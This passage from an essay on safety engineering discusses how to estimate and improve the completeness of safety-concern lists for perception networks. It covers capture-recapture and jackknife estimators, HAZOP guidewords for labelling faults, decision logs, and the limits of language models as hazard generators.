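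The formula also assumes that all items are equally easy to find. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated pairs of software inspectors under 48 sets of conditions. In one, a document has 20 easy defects, which each inspector has a 72 percent chance of finding, and 10 hard ones, which each has an 8 percent chance of finding. On average, each inspector finds 15.2 defects, including 10.4 that both find. The formula then gives a total of about 22. The inspectors have found 20 defects between them, so they would conclude that about two remain, when there are actually ten left.

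Well-published problems are like defects that are easy to find, while a fault in one company's labelling guideline is like a defect that is hard to find. Two teams can both list nearly all the well-known problems, and so estimate that few are missing, while both miss the obscure ones. Attention bias therefore causes a list to miss problems and also causes the estimate to understate how many it missed.

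Other errors make the estimate too high. Borg and colleagues excluded papers on requirements and software architecture, so their search was less likely to find some of the problems that Adler and colleagues could list. A difference in scope like this reduces the overlap and raises the estimated total. The same happens if a workshop asks one engineer to look only at labels and another only at sensors. Dividing the work may well produce a better list, but the overlap can then no longer be used to estimate how many concerns are still missing.

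Webster and Kemp recommend making an estimate even when some items are harder to find than others, because a lower bound is better than nothing. This is sensible if the searchers had the same scope. But most of the published concern lists have different scopes and overlapping authors. These two problems bias the estimate in opposite directions, so it is not reliably a lower or an upper bound.

### Results from software inspection and literature searches

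Software engineers can test the method on documents whose defects they already know. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues used data from NASA professionals who had read requirements documents alone. One document described a cash machine and had 29 known defects. For each document, the researchers formed every possible group of two or more inspectors and compared the resulting estimates with the true number of defects.

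The estimates were usually too low, and groups of fewer than four inspectors gave poor results. Even the best-suited method for groups of three had a median error above 27 percent. With four or more inspectors, methods that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors between 5 and 16 percent. Briand and colleagues recommend one called the jackknife, which in its simplest form is

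N = D + f₁ × (k − 1) / k

Here k is the number of inspectors, D is the number of different defects they found, and f₁ is the number of defects that only one inspector found. If four engineers name 20 different concerns, and eight of those are each named by only one engineer, the estimated total is 20 + 8 × 3/4 = 26. The estimate rises with f₁ because many one-person findings suggest that another person would find more.

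*A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models* (2000) tried to correct estimates that are always too low by adding an amount based on how far off the estimates were in earlier inspections. It identified theoretical limits to this approach, and the data confirmed them.

An estimate can be wrong and still lead to the right decision. El Emam and Laitenberger describe a company that wants its inspections to find at least 57 percent of the defects in a document. Inspectors find 20 of 30, or 67 percent. A method that underestimates the total by 20 percent puts it at 24 and the success rate at 83 percent, but the document passes either way. In their simulation with two inspectors, Chapman's estimator led to the best decisions, and did better than always passing the document.

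The matching rule can reverse such a decision for a concern list. Suppose a company stops searching once it has found an estimated 80 percent of concerns. In the example with ten and seven entries, it would stop under the loose rule, which gives 12 of an estimated 14 concerns (86 percent), but continue under the strict rule, which gives 14 of about 23 (60 percent).

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) found that most of the software research evaluated the models, and that most evaluations recommended the jackknife. It also found a need for more experience with real applications. The method had therefore passed several tests on known defects, but there was little evidence that it helped companies decide when to stop looking for more.

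Medical researchers have tried capture–mark–recapture on literature searches. Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009), in *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule*, applied it to a finished review of computer tools that help doctors treat osteoporosis. The review had searched four databases and, after screening titles and abstracts, had 1,246 possibly relevant papers of an estimated 1,838. After the full texts were read, it had 42 of an estimated 49. So the search may have missed nearly 600 possibly relevant papers but only about seven that belonged in the review. Kastner and colleagues want more studies before anyone relies on the method to end a search. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* estimates that a review of trauma care with 40 articles missed three, with a 95 percent confidence interval from zero to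 six.

Overlap was easier to measure in these reviews than in concern lists, since two databases either contain the same paper or they don't. Adler and colleagues could have used the method when selecting papers, because two people judged each paper separately. The overlap between the papers each person accepted would give an estimate of how many relevant papers both rejected. This estimate would not cover papers outside the database, or problems that nobody had written a paper about.

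### Private lists and outsiders

Asking at least four people to write down their concerns before they meet avoids the loss of ideas seen in group experiments when people had to take turns. It also records who thought of what, which is necessary for the jackknife. The NASA inspectors worked this way, and Briand and colleagues regard finding defects as mainly an individual activity. For a concern list, this takes a few hours per person and some extra work to match the entries. The organiser has to collect the lists before the discussion, because people who have heard each other's ideas are no longer independent.

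More people with the same background may add little. In an experiment by Porter and colleagues, which El Emam and Laitenberger describe, two code inspectors found significantly more defects than one, but four did hardly better than two. This supports giving the third and fourth places to people with different experience, such as a labelling supervisor or a train driver, instead of two more machine-learning specialists.

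As in the earlier workshop example, inviting more specialists does little to reveal a fault in the labelling guideline. However, the evidence for inviting outsiders is indirect. Outsiders also need someone to explain what the network does, they may suggest problems that belong to another part of the vehicle, and the company has to trust them with confidential material. The railway interviews suggest that their most useful contributions may be specific examples for existing entries.

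### Grey literature and failure reports

A literature survey can also miss fewer papers by searching more sources. Adler and colleagues searched only Scopus. Even a search that does well on average can leave gaps in a particular review. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* reports that two medical databases plus Google Scholar found 96 percent of the relevant papers across many reviews, but for any single review, there was a 33 percent chance that this combination missed more than 5 percent of that review's relevant papers.

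Searching grey literature is less obviously worthwhile. *Is the coverage of google scholar enough to be used alone* examined 29 medical reviews with 755 studies, of which only five appeared solely in grey literature. This finding may not apply to deep-learning safety, because medical researchers often publish their trials in journals, while a car maker has little reason to publish its labelling mistakes. For perception networks, talking to practitioners may be a better use of time than searching for more reports, as it was for the training faults in the taxonomy of deep-learning faults.

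Failure reports are slow to read and rarely identify a cause inside the network, as the Tempe investigation showed. They work best as prompts for checking the list. For each report, a team can ask which listed concerns could have caused the failure and add a candidate concern if none could. This takes perhaps an hour per case and tests the list against events that nobody selected for their research interest.

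### Keeping a log of merged and rejected entries

A decision log records every candidate concern, who proposed it, what the editors did with it and why. The Bosch revision contains one good example in its discussion of efficiency. A log entry for it could read:

- **Candidate:** the network needs too much time or computing power.
- **Decision:** move it under the evaluation of safety.
- **Reason:** a late prediction can do the same harm as a false one.
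- **Reopen if:** limited hardware rules out a backup network.

With such a log, outsiders could see whether a concern is missing because nobody thought of it or because the editors put it elsewhere. They could also repeat a capture-recapture estimate under a stricter or looser matching rule, which they can't do from a finished list. The people who derived risk sources from the EU AI Act documented their merging in detail, so keeping a log is feasible, but their example doesn't prove that a log makes a list more complete.

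Writing a few lines per decision takes little time. Fear of liability, which already discourages some companies from recording hazards, could be a greater obstacle. A consortium could reduce this fear by publishing reasons without names or details of any one company's product.

### Deriving concerns with guidewords

Guideword analysis starts from a description of the system, whereas surveys and workshops start from what somebody already knows. Chemical engineers developed it as the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. They divide a plant into parts, list the properties of each part, such as flow or temperature, and combine every property with a fixed set of words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For "no flow", they ask what could stop the flow and what would happen next.

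The same method can be applied to the boxes that people draw around pedestrians in training images:

| Guideword | Question | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| No | Can a pedestrian have no box? | The guideline excludes people who are more than half hidden |
| More | Can a box contain more than the pedestrian? | It includes a pram or a bicycle |
| Part of | Can a box cover only part of the pedestrian? | It leaves out legs behind a parked car |
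| Other than | Can a box have the wrong label? | A scooter rider is marked as a pedestrian |
| Late | Can a box belong to an earlier moment? | The camera and another sensor have different clocks |

The first row leads to the labelling fault that only one of five engineers knew about in the earlier workshop example. The word "no" prompts the question, so nobody needs to have read a paper about the fault or seen it before. Guidewords are therefore less exposed to attention bias than a literature search, although people still have to think of the answers.

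Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) brought the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They applied guidewords to a general model of how a vision system works and published a checklist of more than 900 hazards. They looked for these hazards in two well-known datasets for stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras. Six stereo algorithms performed worse on the hazardous parts of the images than on average. This confirms that the entries describe real difficulties, but it can't show that the checklist is complete.

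Most of these entries are situations that make an image hard to interpret, so they are closer to triggering conditions than to safety concerns. That explains much of why there are 900 of them and only fourteen concerns on the Bosch list. To derive concerns, engineers would have to apply the guidewords to development as well, including data collection, labelling, training and testing.

The main drawback is the number of questions. A process with six steps, four properties per step and seven guidewords gives 168 combinations, many of which make no sense or repeat each other. The analysis also covers only what is in the description of the system, so if the engineers leave labelling out of their diagram, it will miss problems with labelling. It is still a useful third source because its gaps come from the diagram rather than from the literature, as a survey's do.

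### Help from language models

Language models could reduce two of these burdens by screening papers and proposing hazards. Screening is easier to check, because people can judge a random sample of the papers the model rejected. A model could also let a team screen ten times as many papers, which would help most in finding rarely reported problems.

A model that learns from earlier selections, like the classifier trained on Carlini's list, can repeat any bias in those selections. A classifier trained on the 43 papers in the mapping study would probably find more papers like those 43. It would be safer to give the model written criteria and check separately how it treats papers on neglected topics.

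Having the model propose hazards carries a greater risk of repeating the literature, because it learned from published text. It can easily name adversarial examples as a weakness of a pedestrian detector, but it cannot identify what one company's labelling guideline leaves out. Running it again does not provide an independent search. If two runs each give 30 hazards and share 28, the formula gives a total of 32, which is the number of different hazards already found. This total reflects what the model tends to write and is weak evidence of how many hazards exist.

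Counting a model's suggestions is therefore a poor test of whether it helps. In a better test, engineers would write their own lists before seeing the model's, check each suggestion they had not listed against the real system, and record how many papers exist on each confirmed problem. If nearly all of these problems have many papers, the model mostly repeats what the literature already emphasizes, but if many have few papers, it adds something that a survey would probably miss.

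The model should be more likely to find missing concerns if it works from the project's own documents. Given the labelling guideline and the guideword "no", it could flag the sentence that excludes half-hidden pedestrians, even if no paper has discussed such a rule. The company would have to give the model access to confidential files, and engineers would have to reject wrong or trivial suggestions. They should also log those rejections, because a reviewer in a hurry may dismiss an unfamiliar problem more readily than a well-known one.
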